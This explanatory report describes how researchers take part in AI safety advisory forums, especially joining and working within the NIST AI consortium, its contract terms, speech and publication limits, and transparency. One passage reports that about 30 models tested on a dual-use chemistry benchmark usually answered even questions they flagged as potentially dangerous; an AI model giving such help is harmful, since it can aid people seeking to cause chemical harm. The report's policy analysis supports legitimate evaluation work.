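# Public advisory forums on AI safety: how researchers take part and what their advice changes

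## What advisory forums on AI safety are

Advisory forums on AI safety are the consortia, committees and consultations through which governments get technical advice from outside experts while they write guidelines, standards and rules for artificial intelligence. The experts come from universities, AI companies, nonprofits and professional bodies. Some forums accept written comments from anyone, while others admit only people a government has nominated. One large example is a consortium of more than 280 organizations at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

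### Why governments ask outsiders

A rule that AI systems must be safe is of little use until someone can measure whether a system meets it, and the methods for doing so are immature. NIST acknowledged in the notice that founded its consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), that it needed better ways to evaluate and validate AI systems to put its AI risk management framework into practice. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, better evaluation would reduce officials' uncertainty and let them decide faster.

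Testing also requires access to models that private companies own. Governments rely partly on independent evaluators for this, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who get inconsistent access, limited and often unverifiable information about the models, and days rather than weeks to test them.

Systems that a company runs only internally are even harder for outsiders to examine. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which such systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Part of the problem is that a regulator needs facts such as the amount of computing power behind a model to show that a law covers its developer, but has no authority to demand them until it has shown this. Legislators have begun to address the problem. New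 York's RAISE Act will make large developers file disclosure statements, which gives the state a register of the companies it oversees. California's SB 53 creates no such register, but both laws require confidential quarterly summaries of the developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Assessing AI's harms also takes expertise in the harms themselves. For example, finding out how much a chatbot would help a novice make a toxic chemical takes chemists as well as AI researchers, and the responsible office may be small. The NIST office that tests new models has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

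Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, helped that office with chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government picked the subject, and Scale assembled 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale had PhD-level reviewers check the questions, then tested about 30 leading models on them. The models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private because models can score well on a widely distributed test just by having learned it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government still has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

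Fenkell also said that Scale could build many more such tests, in any field the government cares about. Scale sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in how much testing governments want. This is a general difficulty, because the people who know most about AI systems often work for organizations with a stake in the rules.

### Guidelines, standards and laws

NIST is a measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. Congress established it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its work includes evaluating fingerprint-recognition systems, which it has done since the 1960s. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony to two congressional subcommittees in 2023, Tabassi called NIST "a non-regulatory agency" that relies on feedback from industry, universities, nonprofits and the rest of government. If a company ignores NIST's advice on AI, NIST cannot fine it or take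 its model off the market.

Three sorts of document matter here, and they differ in who writes them and whom they bind.

A guideline is published advice that nobody has to follow unless a law, contract or regulator requires it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is one example. Congress ordered NIST to write it, but companies can choose whether to use it.

A standard is a specification that a recognized standards body has approved through its formal procedure. In the United States, most of these bodies are private nonprofits. One of them, IEEE, publishes the 802.11 standards that keep Wi-Fi equipment from interfering with other devices. Standards are voluntary, at least at first.

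A law binds everyone it covers, and it often requires them to meet a technical standard that the legislature names.

NIST's *Documentary Standards* uses building safety to show how advice passes from the body that gives it to a standards group and then to a government. After the World Trade Center and the Champlain Towers South apartment block in Florida collapsed, NIST investigated the causes and recommended ways to make similar buildings safer. Groups such as the International Code Council, not NIST, write the building standards. They may turn the recommendations into model codes, often with NIST researchers taking part. Builders have to follow the codes once a government writes them into law. A different body controls each step and can change or drop the advice.

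There are exceptions, such as the standards that NIST issues for government computer systems. But federal policy favors the indirect route. As NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* explains, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act directs federal agencies to adopt voluntary consensus standards wherever possible and to avoid creating their own. A standard that a private committee agrees on can therefore shape what a federal agency does. NIST's guidelines also contribute to such standards. Its Cybersecurity Framework, for example, became the basis of an international standard.

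### Five kinds of forum

A **research consortium** is a group of organizations that do technical work alongside a government laboratory. Members of the NIST consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory works with an outside organization without paying it. Members contribute expertise, data, models or meeting space. The work produces test methods, guidelines and "zero drafts", which are preliminary standards that NIST gives a private standards body as a starting text. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* rules out individual membership, so a researcher can take part only through a member organization.

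**Public comment** requires much less of a participant. An agency publishes a draft and sets a deadline, anyone may respond in writing, and the agency decides what to change. In November 2026 NIST opened comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help an AI model gives a user beyond what the user already knows (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). NIST is taking responses until 22 February 2027.

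On a **standards committee**, experts from industry, government, universities and elsewhere work toward a specification that all interested parties can accept. They contribute technical knowledge and propose wording. Government staff, such as those from NIST, may take part, but the committee belongs to the standards body.

An **appointed expert panel** is a group of people whom governments or international bodies choose for their knowledge. Its members contribute evidence and judgment, and the panel usually produces a report. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) state that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according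 to the Australian Government's page on it (2026). The UN has since convened its own scientific panel, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites that panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026. In the United States, panels that advise the executive branch may fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which sets rules on balance, open meetings and records.

A **drafting forum** writes the text that companies will follow. The European Union used one for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and outside participants contributed to them. Providers of general-purpose models can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, companies that sign the code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models,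 information about them and time to finish the work.

| Kind and example | Convener | Who takes part | Product | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research consortium: NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | NIST | Organizations under contract | Test methods, guidelines, zero drafts | None of its own |
| Public comment: draft on measuring uplift | NIST's AI center | Anyone | Revised guideline | None of its own |
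| Standards committee: technical committees of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | ISO and IEC | Experts from industry, government, universities and elsewhere | International standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| Appointed expert panel: *International AI Safety Report* | Nations that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, UK | Nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU | Report on the scientific evidence | None |
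| Drafting forum: code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Union | Independent expert drafters and outside participants | Code of practice | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with a binding law |

One piece of advice can pass through several of these forums. A group in the NIST consortium can help write a zero draft, a standards committee can rework it, and a legislature can later require compliance with the resulting standard.

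### The NIST consortium and NIST's AI center

Two bodies at NIST have had confusingly similar names. One is a consortium of outside organizations that work with NIST, and the other is a center, which is a government office with its own staff.

The consortium began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), and NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

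The center and the research consortium were more closely linked at the start. When the consortium launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, NIST housed it under the AI Safety Institute. By June 2025, NIST's fact sheet *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) listed the center and the consortium as separate activities. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current duties are to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

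The center also works with outsiders, which adds to the confusion. Scale's chemistry test came out of a CRADA with the center, so an organization can hold that type of contract without belonging to the consortium. The center also leads TRAINS, a taskforce on national-security testing, but that is a coordinating group inside government. NIST describes its participants as experts from government agencies, more than ten of them by May 2026.

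NIST is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to NIST's *Super intelligence*. The new term covers the same technology. The consortium has kept "AI" in its name, but NIST's page inviting applications now refers to building a measurement science for super intelligence.

### Four degrees of influence

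A researcher considering giving time to one of these forums needs to know what they could do there and how anyone could tell afterwards whether it made a difference. The second question has no single answer, because "influence" can mean at least four things.

The weakest form of participation is being present, which means having a seat or having sent in a comment. Presence is easy to count, and conveners like to publish the numbers. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* reports more than 600 letters of interest from organizations that wanted to join. A public working group on generative AI that NIST launched in June 2023 drew about 1,000 participants, by Tabassi's figures. Such numbers measure willingness to help, and they can include members who never speak at a meeting.

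Being heard means that the people who write the document considered the advice. Published replies to comments, or minutes of staff discussing the advice, would be evidence of this. An official assurance alone is much weaker evidence. For example, the House Science Committee (2026) wrote in a hearing charter that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 "incorporates the feedback from more than 10,000 public comments". Many of those comments will have contradicted one another, so the plan cannot have followed them all, and the total does not show which ones influenced it.

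A participant can also have text adopted. This is easier to check, because anyone with the submission and the final document can compare them. But a match doesn't prove that the submission led to the change, since several people may have proposed it or the agency may have already planned it. NIST warned in its founding notice for the consortium that it "cannot guarantee that all submissions will be utilized", and the application page carried the same warning in October 2026.

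The strongest claim is that advice changed a decision, meaning that an agency, legislature, standards body or company acted differently than it would have without the advice. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as a record of the agency's position before and after the advice or an official's account of why the position changed. One candidate is NIST's work after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which News From The States reports led to changes in building codes and in public safety communications standards. This is good evidence that NIST's findings can change rules, but much weaker evidence that an outside member of a NIST forum can, because NIST's own investigators did the work and did it in the aftermath of a disaster.

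The four do not always occur in order. A researcher's wording may go into a guideline that no company ever uses, so the advice changes the text but no decisions. A biologist's remark in a closed meeting may persuade an agency to abandon a badly designed test without appearing in any published document.

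## How an organization joins the NIST consortium and who directs its work

Only organizations can join the NIST consortium, so a researcher must first get an employer or another host to apply. NIST estimates that the application takes about five minutes. Most of the work comes later, when NIST screens the applicant, signs a contract with it, and assigns its people to a group.

### The letter of interest

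An organization applies by sending NIST a letter of interest. It gives an address and a point of contact, then answers three questions: what role it would play in the consortium, what expertise it would bring, and what products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST asked for the same three items in 2023. Applicants can send the letter by web form, email or post. Those using the web form also name a project team and a principal investigator, who becomes the organization's main contact on research. An applicant without a team yet can enter "UNKNOWN".

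The letter should leave out trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in it as proprietary. Members get more protection once they have signed, because the law on CRADAs, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, forbids disclosure of trade secrets from a partner in such an agreement.

Applicants also need to describe their expertise in the terms NIST currently uses, which have changed. The 2023 notice listed 17 fields in which members might contribute. In October 2026, the application page listed 11, made up of ten from the 2023 notice and a new one, security vulnerabilities. NIST had dropped AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods. Smith (2025) reported in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed some of these terms when it rewrote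 the agreement in March 2025. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities can still apply, since testing and evaluation remain on the list, but it would do better to describe itself as an evaluation group than as an AI safety group.

### Who can join, and when

Any organization that is a legal entity and has something to contribute can apply, but individuals cannot. This restriction seems to be NIST's own choice, because the statute lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with "other persons" as well as with companies, universities and nonprofits. An independent researcher therefore needs a host organization willing to sign a contract and name the researcher in it.

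NIST encourages organizations outside the United States to apply. The first membership list, published in February 2024, included Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, both based in Britain, and SaferAI, based in France (NIST 2024). But the CRADA statute treats some foreign applicants differently. When a foreign company or government controls an applicant, the laboratory's director is supposed to consider, where appropriate, whether that country's government lets American organizations make similar agreements. The director must also give preference to businesses in the United States that agree to do most of any resulting manufacturing there. It is unclear how much either rule matters for a consortium that writes test methods. If the law bars an organization from signing a CRADA, NIST can offer it a different kind of agreement.

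NIST screens and verifies every applicant before inviting it to sign. It says only that this follows its "internal processes and procedures", so an applicant cannot know in advance what might disqualify it. NIST selects among organizations that have sent complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Under the published rules, an early and complete letter therefore counts for more than a strong research record, although the unpublished screening may matter more than either.

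In the first round, sending a letter did not guarantee a place. NIST received about twice as many letters as it eventually had members, and it has not explained the difference. It may have turned some applicants away, and others may have lost interest once they read the contract.

Organizations currently have no deadline for sending letters to join. In the Federal Register notice that renamed the consortium, NIST (2026) promised to accept letters continuously, with reviews "likely occurring biannually" (here, about twice a year). The first review was due to begin within 60 days of 29 May 2026.

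NIST may stop accepting letters again. In November 2023 it also said that it would take letters "on an ongoing basis", but it closed the first round after 75 days, on 15 January 2024. It was still refusing new letters in June 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), updated that month. The next general invitation came in May 2026, so an organization that missed the first round had to wait more than two years.

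### Signing, naming people and joining a group

An organization that passes screening signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The person who signs must have legal authority to bind the organization. A principal investigator can sign only if the organization has granted that authority, and professors at large universities usually don't have it.

The contract must name everyone from the organization who will take part, including people who help informally or temporarily and people who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. A student who runs experiments for a colleague in the consortium must therefore be named.

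The final step is assignment to a group. In May 2026, NIST announced six task groups, on subjects ranging from documentation templates to chemical and biological security. Applicants can read short descriptions of the groups, but NIST gives the full list of activities, with their goals and expected outcomes, only to members, so an organization has to commit before it can see everything it might work on.

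According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, NIST may also set up separate research groups on national security. NIST alone would choose their members, so ordinary membership would not entitle a laboratory to a place. Those chosen would have to meet additional security requirements, which NIST planned to settle later.

### What members agreed to in 2023

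The consortium's 2023 agreement is public, and it is the best available guide to what membership involves.

Each member pays $1,000 a year and must also make an intellectual contribution. NIST cannot pay members because the statute lets a federal laboratory provide staff, services, facilities and equipment "but not funds to non-Federal parties". A university laboratory therefore has to find money for salaries, computing and travel elsewhere.

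For most members, the staff time will be a bigger burden than the fee. If three researchers each spend two hours a week on consortium work for 50 weeks, their laboratory gives up 300 hours a year. A large AI company can assign this work to a policy employee, but a small nonprofit may have to take the time from research that a funder is expecting.

Members promise "reasonable efforts", so they must try but do not guarantee a result. This term suits research, since an experiment can fail through nobody's fault, but it also makes it hard to hold members to a schedule. A member that does little may be able to claim its efforts were reasonable, and a group that depends on several such members may never finish.

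The consortium agreement's clause on inventions is less usual. Members dedicate inventions from the joint work to the public domain, where anyone can use them without permission or payment. By default, the CRADA statute lets a partner keep ownership of anything its own employees invent alone, in return for giving the government a free license to use it. The clause is probably compatible with the statute, because under the statute a partner "may retain title", and a member can choose to give that up by signing.

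A good argument for the clause is that consortium work is supposed to feed into guidelines and standards, and a company would be reluctant to adopt a test method if a competitor held the patent. But a university with an active patent office may object, and a start-up that hopes to sell a testing tool has reason to develop it outside the consortium.

A member can leave on 30 days' notice but cannot take back an invention that is already in the public domain. The agreement as a whole runs to January 2029. Separate clauses restrict what members may publish and say about the work.

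The terms can also change during membership. NIST offers every member the same amendment and may terminate the membership of any that refuses to sign. No member can negotiate a private exception, so a large company cannot get better terms than a university laboratory.

### Who makes the decisions

Under the 2023 agreement, steering committees help plan the consortium's work. NIST's consortium manager assigns members to groups and has the final say on other decisions. Members can suggest a project, argue for a method or object to a draft, but cannot outvote NIST.

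Members of the NIST consortium have no formal share in deciding its rules, but some members of other collaborations do. CESMII, a US smart manufacturing consortium that receives money from the Department of Energy, has a governance board that can amend its bylaws. Members in CESMII's third tier appoint some of the board, and each appointee must be an owner, director, officer or employee of a member. The members don't have complete control, because the chief executive can appoint up to five board members with the approval of others. While the federal agreement lasts, an amendment also needs a favorable compliance recommendation from the Department of Energy and the University of California, Los Angeles.

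In a standards committee, consensus usually means general agreement and a serious attempt to resolve objections, but it doesn't require unanimity. An expert with a well-founded technical objection can delay a standard until the committee has dealt with it, whereas in the NIST consortium the expert has to persuade the staff.

NIST has a reason to make the final decisions, because it publishes the guidelines under its own name and has to answer for them. Giving each member one vote would not obviously help university researchers, since companies greatly outnumbered universities on the 2024 membership list and could win most disputes. When NIST decides, a NIST manager can side with a lone academic who has better evidence.

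Members have no formal protection if the manager, or the administration above the manager, wants to change the consortium's direction. NIST states on its application page that consortium activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". For example, when NIST announced the reorganization of May 2026, it connected the new scope to a 2020 law, a 2025 executive order and the White House's AI Action Plan. It did not mention a vote or a recommendation by the members. NIST may have consulted some of them privately, but the agreement did not require it to get members' consent before changing direction.

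### How much of the 2023 agreement still applies

NIST has not posted the full 2026 agreement with its application materials. It gives the template only to "qualifying applicants", so an organization has to apply before it can read the agreement. NIST used the same phrase in 2023, and the 2023 agreement is now public, so the current one may be published later. So far NIST has published one passage, in its FAQ, which gives the only statement members may make about the consortium.

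The ban on paying members still applies because it is part of the statute. The duty to contribute also still applies in substance, since the application page still lists what NIST expects members to bring.

NIST is also still using uniform amendments. By the end of July 2026, it had sent drafts to all original members with active agreements. It offered to correct mistakes such as a misspelled name or the wrong principal investigator, but described no procedure for negotiating the terms. NIST has been inconsistent about whether members must sign. Its Federal Register notice says existing members "may be asked" to sign, but its press release from the same day says they must.

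The fee is harder to confirm because NIST's FAQ and application page do not mention one. PolicyRisk says there is "no cost to join", but none of the provisions it lists from the notice supports this. It would be unwise to rely on that claim, since the last published agreement set a fee of $1,000 a year. The two NIST pages also do not mention the invention clause, the 30-day exit, the January 2029 end date, the "reasonable efforts" standard or the manager's final authority.

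These terms probably still apply to the original members, because NIST is amending their contracts rather than replacing them, and an amendment normally leaves the other terms in place. New members may well get the same terms, since running one consortium under two sets of rules would be awkward, but a new applicant should check each term in the template before signing.

### A university laboratory applies in December 2026

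Suppose a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student run a university laboratory that tests whether AI models can help people misuse biology. In December 2026, they decide to join the NIST consortium.

The laboratory is probably not a legal entity, so the university has to be the member. The web form has separate fields for an organization's legal and public names. NIST's lists often show both the university and the unit doing the work. For example, Purdue University appeared in 2024 with its Governance and Responsible AI Lab, and the University at Buffalo had separate entries for two of its centers. Before applying, the professor should find out whether another department has already joined. If so, it may be simpler to ask that department about adding the three researchers to the existing contract.

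The professor writes the letter, offers the laboratory's experience in designing biological tests, and asks to work with the task group on chemical and biological security. NIST does not have to grant that request.

NIST's application page gives no date for the second review. The first was due to begin in the summer, so if NIST keeps to two reviews a year, the second should fall around the turn of the year. If the letter arrives too late for that review, the laboratory might wait until the middle of 2027 for an answer.

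If NIST accepts the application, the university's research contracts office will probably sign the CRADA. The professor can be the principal investigator without signing. The contract must include all three researchers and a technician who prepares their data, even if the technician never attends a meeting.

If the 2023 terms still apply, the university will pay $1,000 a year, or about $2,000 for membership from early 2027 to January 2029. Its researchers would also spend time on the consortium's work. The university's patent office should read the invention clause, because a testing method that the laboratory develops in the consortium could end up in the public domain.

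A laboratory may be able to call itself a member before it has finished joining. NIST marked five organizations on its 2024 list as "provisional" members, without defining the term. A research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign also began as a provisional member that February, according to Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*. Provisional status probably meant some paperwork was incomplete. It would not let a laboratory bring extra people today, because NIST's current rule on naming participants covers provisional participants.

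Suppose the laboratory hires a fourth researcher in March 2027, after the university has signed. The professor asks NIST's consortium manager to add the new researcher. NIST verifies the change and prepares an amendment, and the university signs it. The researcher still cannot attend a meeting or help with the research until NIST returns a copy signed by both sides.

In July 2026 NIST was postponing personnel changes for existing members until it had finished the amendments that followed the renaming, and it gave no date for finishing them. The laboratory can avoid some of the delay by naming in the original contract everyone likely to contribute, including people who may help only occasionally.

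## What members may publish or say, and what the public can see

A laboratory that joins the NIST consortium accepts limits on when it can publish data it produces there and what it can say about the consortium. Outsiders learn little about the work, because NIST has released few records of it and does not appear to run the consortium under the federal law on open advisory meetings.

### When a member can publish

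Under the 2023 agreement, a member that produces data as part of the consortium's research plan shares them with NIST. The member must then keep the data from anyone outside the consortium until NIST publishes the collective results, which combine the work of all the members. Members get 30 days to review the collective results before publication, and can publish their own parts only afterward.

This agreement sets no deadline for NIST to publish, so members must wait however long that takes, and may have to wait indefinitely if NIST abandons a project.

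This matters most to junior academics. Suppose a doctoral student collects data for the consortium in spring 2027, hoping to submit a conference paper that September and finish a thesis in 2028. The student can do both if NIST publishes in July, but will miss the conference if NIST is still revising its draft in September. If NIST still hasn't published when the thesis is due, the student may have to leave the data out, because an examiner whose university isn't in the consortium counts as an outsider.

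The safest course is to keep thesis research separate from consortium work. The rule covers data produced under the research plan, so it should not affect experiments that the laboratory ran earlier or runs independently. The laboratory should record which experiments belong to the consortium before starting them, because this will be hard to prove later. It should also ask whether the restriction continues after a member leaves. NIST's similar agreement for a consortium on food testing, announced in May 2026, does not resolve that question.

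NIST gives some of its other partners more freedom to publish. Its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the standard template for working with a single partner, lets either side publish once the other has had 30 days to review the paper. The consortium template from NIST's cybersecurity center has no waiting period.

The food consortium has the same rule as the AI consortium, and there the reason is fairly clear. Laboratories measure the same materials, some without knowing what the samples contain, and NIST compares their results under code numbers that hide each laboratory's identity. A laboratory that published early could influence the others' measurements or make its own code easy to guess. The same reasoning would apply if ten AI laboratories ran one test on one model to see whether their scores agreed. It is much weaker for a documentation template, which has no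 result to reveal.

Members cannot use the 30-day review to block publication. In the food agreement, it is meant to ensure that the text contains no proprietary information. A member that disagrees with NIST's conclusion can object, but it can publish its own results only after NIST does.

### What members can say about the consortium

The 2023 agreement included a short description of the consortium that members could use without asking permission. NIST also posted members' own statements in *AISIC Member Perspectives*, where Elizabeth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation group METR, called the launch "a great step towards empirical risk-mitigation".

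The rule is now much stricter. NIST explains in its July 2026 FAQ that the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one set paragraph. The paragraph describes the collaboration and its purpose, states that NIST does not endorse products, and refers readers to the official notices. NIST says that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" against members who go further. Members may share social media posts about consortium news only if the posts came from NIST.

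A member that wants to publish an opinion article must send the draft to NIST, where staff will "review and clear the request". The FAQ lists no criteria, time limit or appeal process for clearance.

The scope of these rules is unclear. The set paragraph restricts statements about the consortium, so a member can presumably still criticize an AI company or support a bill without asking NIST. A researcher could probably write that a published NIST guideline is weak, but would need clearance to add that a task group had warned NIST about the weakness. The instruction on opinion articles doesn't specify a subject, so a cautious university lawyer might tell researchers to submit anything that concerns NIST.

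NIST has good reason to control how members use its name, because a connection with a government laboratory is valuable advertising. In the statements that NIST posted, Adobe praised its own "thoughtful, comprehensive AI ethics program", and Backpack Healthcare pointed out that it was the consortium's only pediatric mental health company. Neither claimed that NIST had approved its products, but some customers might have concluded that it had. If each of the consortium's many members described unfinished work in its own way, readers could also mistake one member's opinion for NIST's position.

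But NIST could address these problems with a narrower rule. Its ordinary template already forbids partners from using NIST's name in advertising or implying an endorsement. NIST announced the food consortium two days before it renamed the AI consortium, and the food agreement still offers approved wording as an option, so NIST does not seem to think every consortium needs the stricter rule.

The 2026 rule also restricts criticism, which has nothing to do with endorsement. Members are the outsiders best placed to know whether NIST ignored a warning or let one company dominate a group, but they need NIST's permission to tell the public. This is a heavy restriction to impose to prevent misleading advertisements, especially on academics and nonprofits whose value as advisers depends on their independence.

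NIST has not defined "appropriate action", but it could probably expel a member. Under the food agreement, either side can end the membership on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. If the AI agreement works the same way, NIST could remove a critic without showing that they had broken a rule.

| Agreement | When a partner can publish its results | What a partner can say |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-party template, 2018 | After a 30-day review by the other side | No implied endorsement; no use of NIST's name in advertising |
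| Cybersecurity center's consortium template | No waiting period | Approved wording is optional |
| AI consortium, 2023 | After NIST publishes the collective results | Approved wording is optional |
| Food consortium, 2026 | After NIST publishes the collective results | Approved wording is optional |
| AI consortium, 2026 | Not public, but probably as in 2023 | Approved wording only; NIST must clear opinion articles |

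### Trade secrets and whistleblowers

The ordinary two-party template lets a company give NIST proprietary information, such as an unpublished technical design. The company must mark the information and share no more than the project needs. NIST must keep it confidential unless a law requires disclosure.

That would be harder to manage among hundreds of members, many of them competitors. The food and cybersecurity agreements avoid this problem by stating that the parties will exchange no proprietary information. A company in such a consortium would need a separate agreement to have NIST examine a secret model.

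NIST can also produce sensitive information itself, for instance by testing something a member has supplied. Under the food agreement, if such findings would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had they come from a company, NIST must withhold them for five years unless the member agrees to their release. NIST's general page on these agreements also mentions protection for up to five years. If the AI consortium has the same clause, a developer might argue that it covers a weakness NIST found in the developer's model. The developer would not necessarily win, since a safety flaw is not much like a typical trade secret, such as a recipe, but the argument could delay publication.

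Both the ordinary template and the food agreement include a whistleblowing clause that preserves existing legal rights to communicate with Congress and to tell an inspector general about lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a serious danger to public health or safety. The clause offers some protection against a broad reading of the rules on speech, but it creates no new rights. A university researcher who reports a danger is protected only if some other law covers that researcher. The clause is also little help to someone who thinks a NIST test method is poor and wants to say so in a newspaper.

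### What outsiders can find out

NIST promised in the consortium's early years that its work would be "open and transparent". But when NIST reorganized the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been "unclear what the organization has been doing".

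NIST published a short report, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, on the members' meeting of December 2024. The report lists the consortium's five areas of work and summarizes three sets of presentations in about a sentence each. It contains no minutes and describes no disagreements, so readers can learn what the members discussed but not who argued for what or whether NIST changed its plans.

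Even the date of the event is uncertain. NIST gives 7 December, but *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024), an announcement from a member company, gives 3 December. Werner also describes the event as "member-only", which means the public could not attend.

Anyone can request documents from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. In April 2024 the journalist Todd Feathers requested the agendas and minutes of every meeting of the consortium, its steering committee and its working groups. The correspondence in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024) shows that NIST sent some documents in an interim response and later closed the request.

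Members' emails to NIST may become public in the same way. In March 2025, the conservative legal organization Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) asked NIST for all communications between AI Safety Institute staff and consortium members that contained certain terms, including "misinformation". The agency can withhold some material, such as trade secrets, but strangers may eventually read a researcher's candid comments to NIST about another member's work.

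Requests of this kind are a poor substitute for routine publication, because the person asking has to know what to ask for and often doesn't get an answer until long after the decision was made.

### Whether the law on advisory committees applies

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 would let the public see much more. Congress passed it partly because some committees seemed redundant, inefficient and poorly supervised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. Another concern was the committees' membership. *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (2011) describes how industry had historically dominated environmental advisory committees.

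The Act requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents. The agency must give the committee a charter, announce its meetings and normally open them to the public. It must also keep minutes and let people see the committee's records, although it can close a meeting or withhold a document for certain legal reasons.

NIST follows these rules elsewhere. In *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2024), NIST announced an open online meeting of that committee for 12 December 2024 and promised to post the agenda on its website. The consortium's members had met in private earlier that month.

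No court ruling or published government opinion appears to settle whether a consortium built on CRADAs must do the same, so the general test has to be applied to it. McDougal (1994), a government lawyer, warned in the memorandum *Federal Advisory Committee Act* that whether the Act covers a group is "very fact-specific" and somewhat uncertain.

FACA applies to a group that the executive branch has "established" or "utilized" to get advice or recommendations. Guidance in the *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, an unofficial copy of federal rules, gives a town hall meeting as an example of a group outside the Act, because the agency doesn't manage or control the people attending, even if they reach a consensus. NIST cannot rely on that reasoning, because it founded the consortium, chooses the members and has the final say over their work.

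NIST's better argument is that the consortium exists to do research. Under 15 USC 3710a, a CRADA is an agreement to do research, and a member that runs experiments and gives NIST the data is doing research. Each member also signs its own contract, and members do not have to vote on a joint recommendation.

But some of the consortium's activities look more like advice. NIST has described the consortium's purpose as developing guidelines and standards for "AI measurement and policy", and Werner reported that participants in the 2024 meeting helped set priorities for the following year. If a task group agreed on what a NIST guideline should recommend and submitted the text as a group, it would be hard to distinguish from an advisory committee. Calling the contract a research agreement would probably not decide whether the group counts as one, since the test depends on what the group does.

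The consortium as a whole probably falls outside FACA because its main legal purpose is joint research. That argument is weaker for a task group that mostly drafts recommendations.

NIST could publish more without conceding that the Act applies. Full openness would be unwise for the group on chemical and biological security, because its discussions might help someone build a weapon. Companies might also say less if competitors and journalists were listening. Neither concern would prevent NIST from publishing agendas, attendance lists and short minutes for the groups that work on documentation templates or draft standards.

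## What researchers contribute to the NIST consortium and what it has produced

NIST divides the consortium's research among groups, so a researcher's work depends mostly on which group NIST assigns them to. From early 2024 the consortium had five working groups, on subjects drawn from a presidential order. In 2026 NIST announced six task groups, which deal mainly with how to measure AI systems. Little of the groups' writing is public. The product NIST most clearly credits to members is a pair of schemes for classifying the tools AI agents use.

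### The five working groups

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told NIST to write several guidelines, and NIST built the consortium's program around them. At the launch in February 2024, NIST said members would help with red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking synthetic content. The working groups had nearly the same names as these areas. In slides for one of its advisory committees, NIST (2024) said the groups' job was to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order.

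NIST's public descriptions of the groups are short, but what each group needed from researchers is fairly clear. The group on generative AI risk management dealt with how organizations find and control the risks of systems that produce text or images. Researchers could give it records of past failures or design a form for reporting risks. In the synthetic content group, they could test whether a watermark, a hidden signal that marks an image as AI-made, survives cropping.

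The capability evaluations group focused on what models can do, especially anything harmful. Researchers could supply benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and threat models, which describe who might misuse a model, what help they would want from it and what other obstacles they would face. Red-teaming specialists could contribute new methods of attack and ways to record an attack so that another laboratory can repeat it. The safety and security group needed people who knew how to build safeguards or protect a model from theft.

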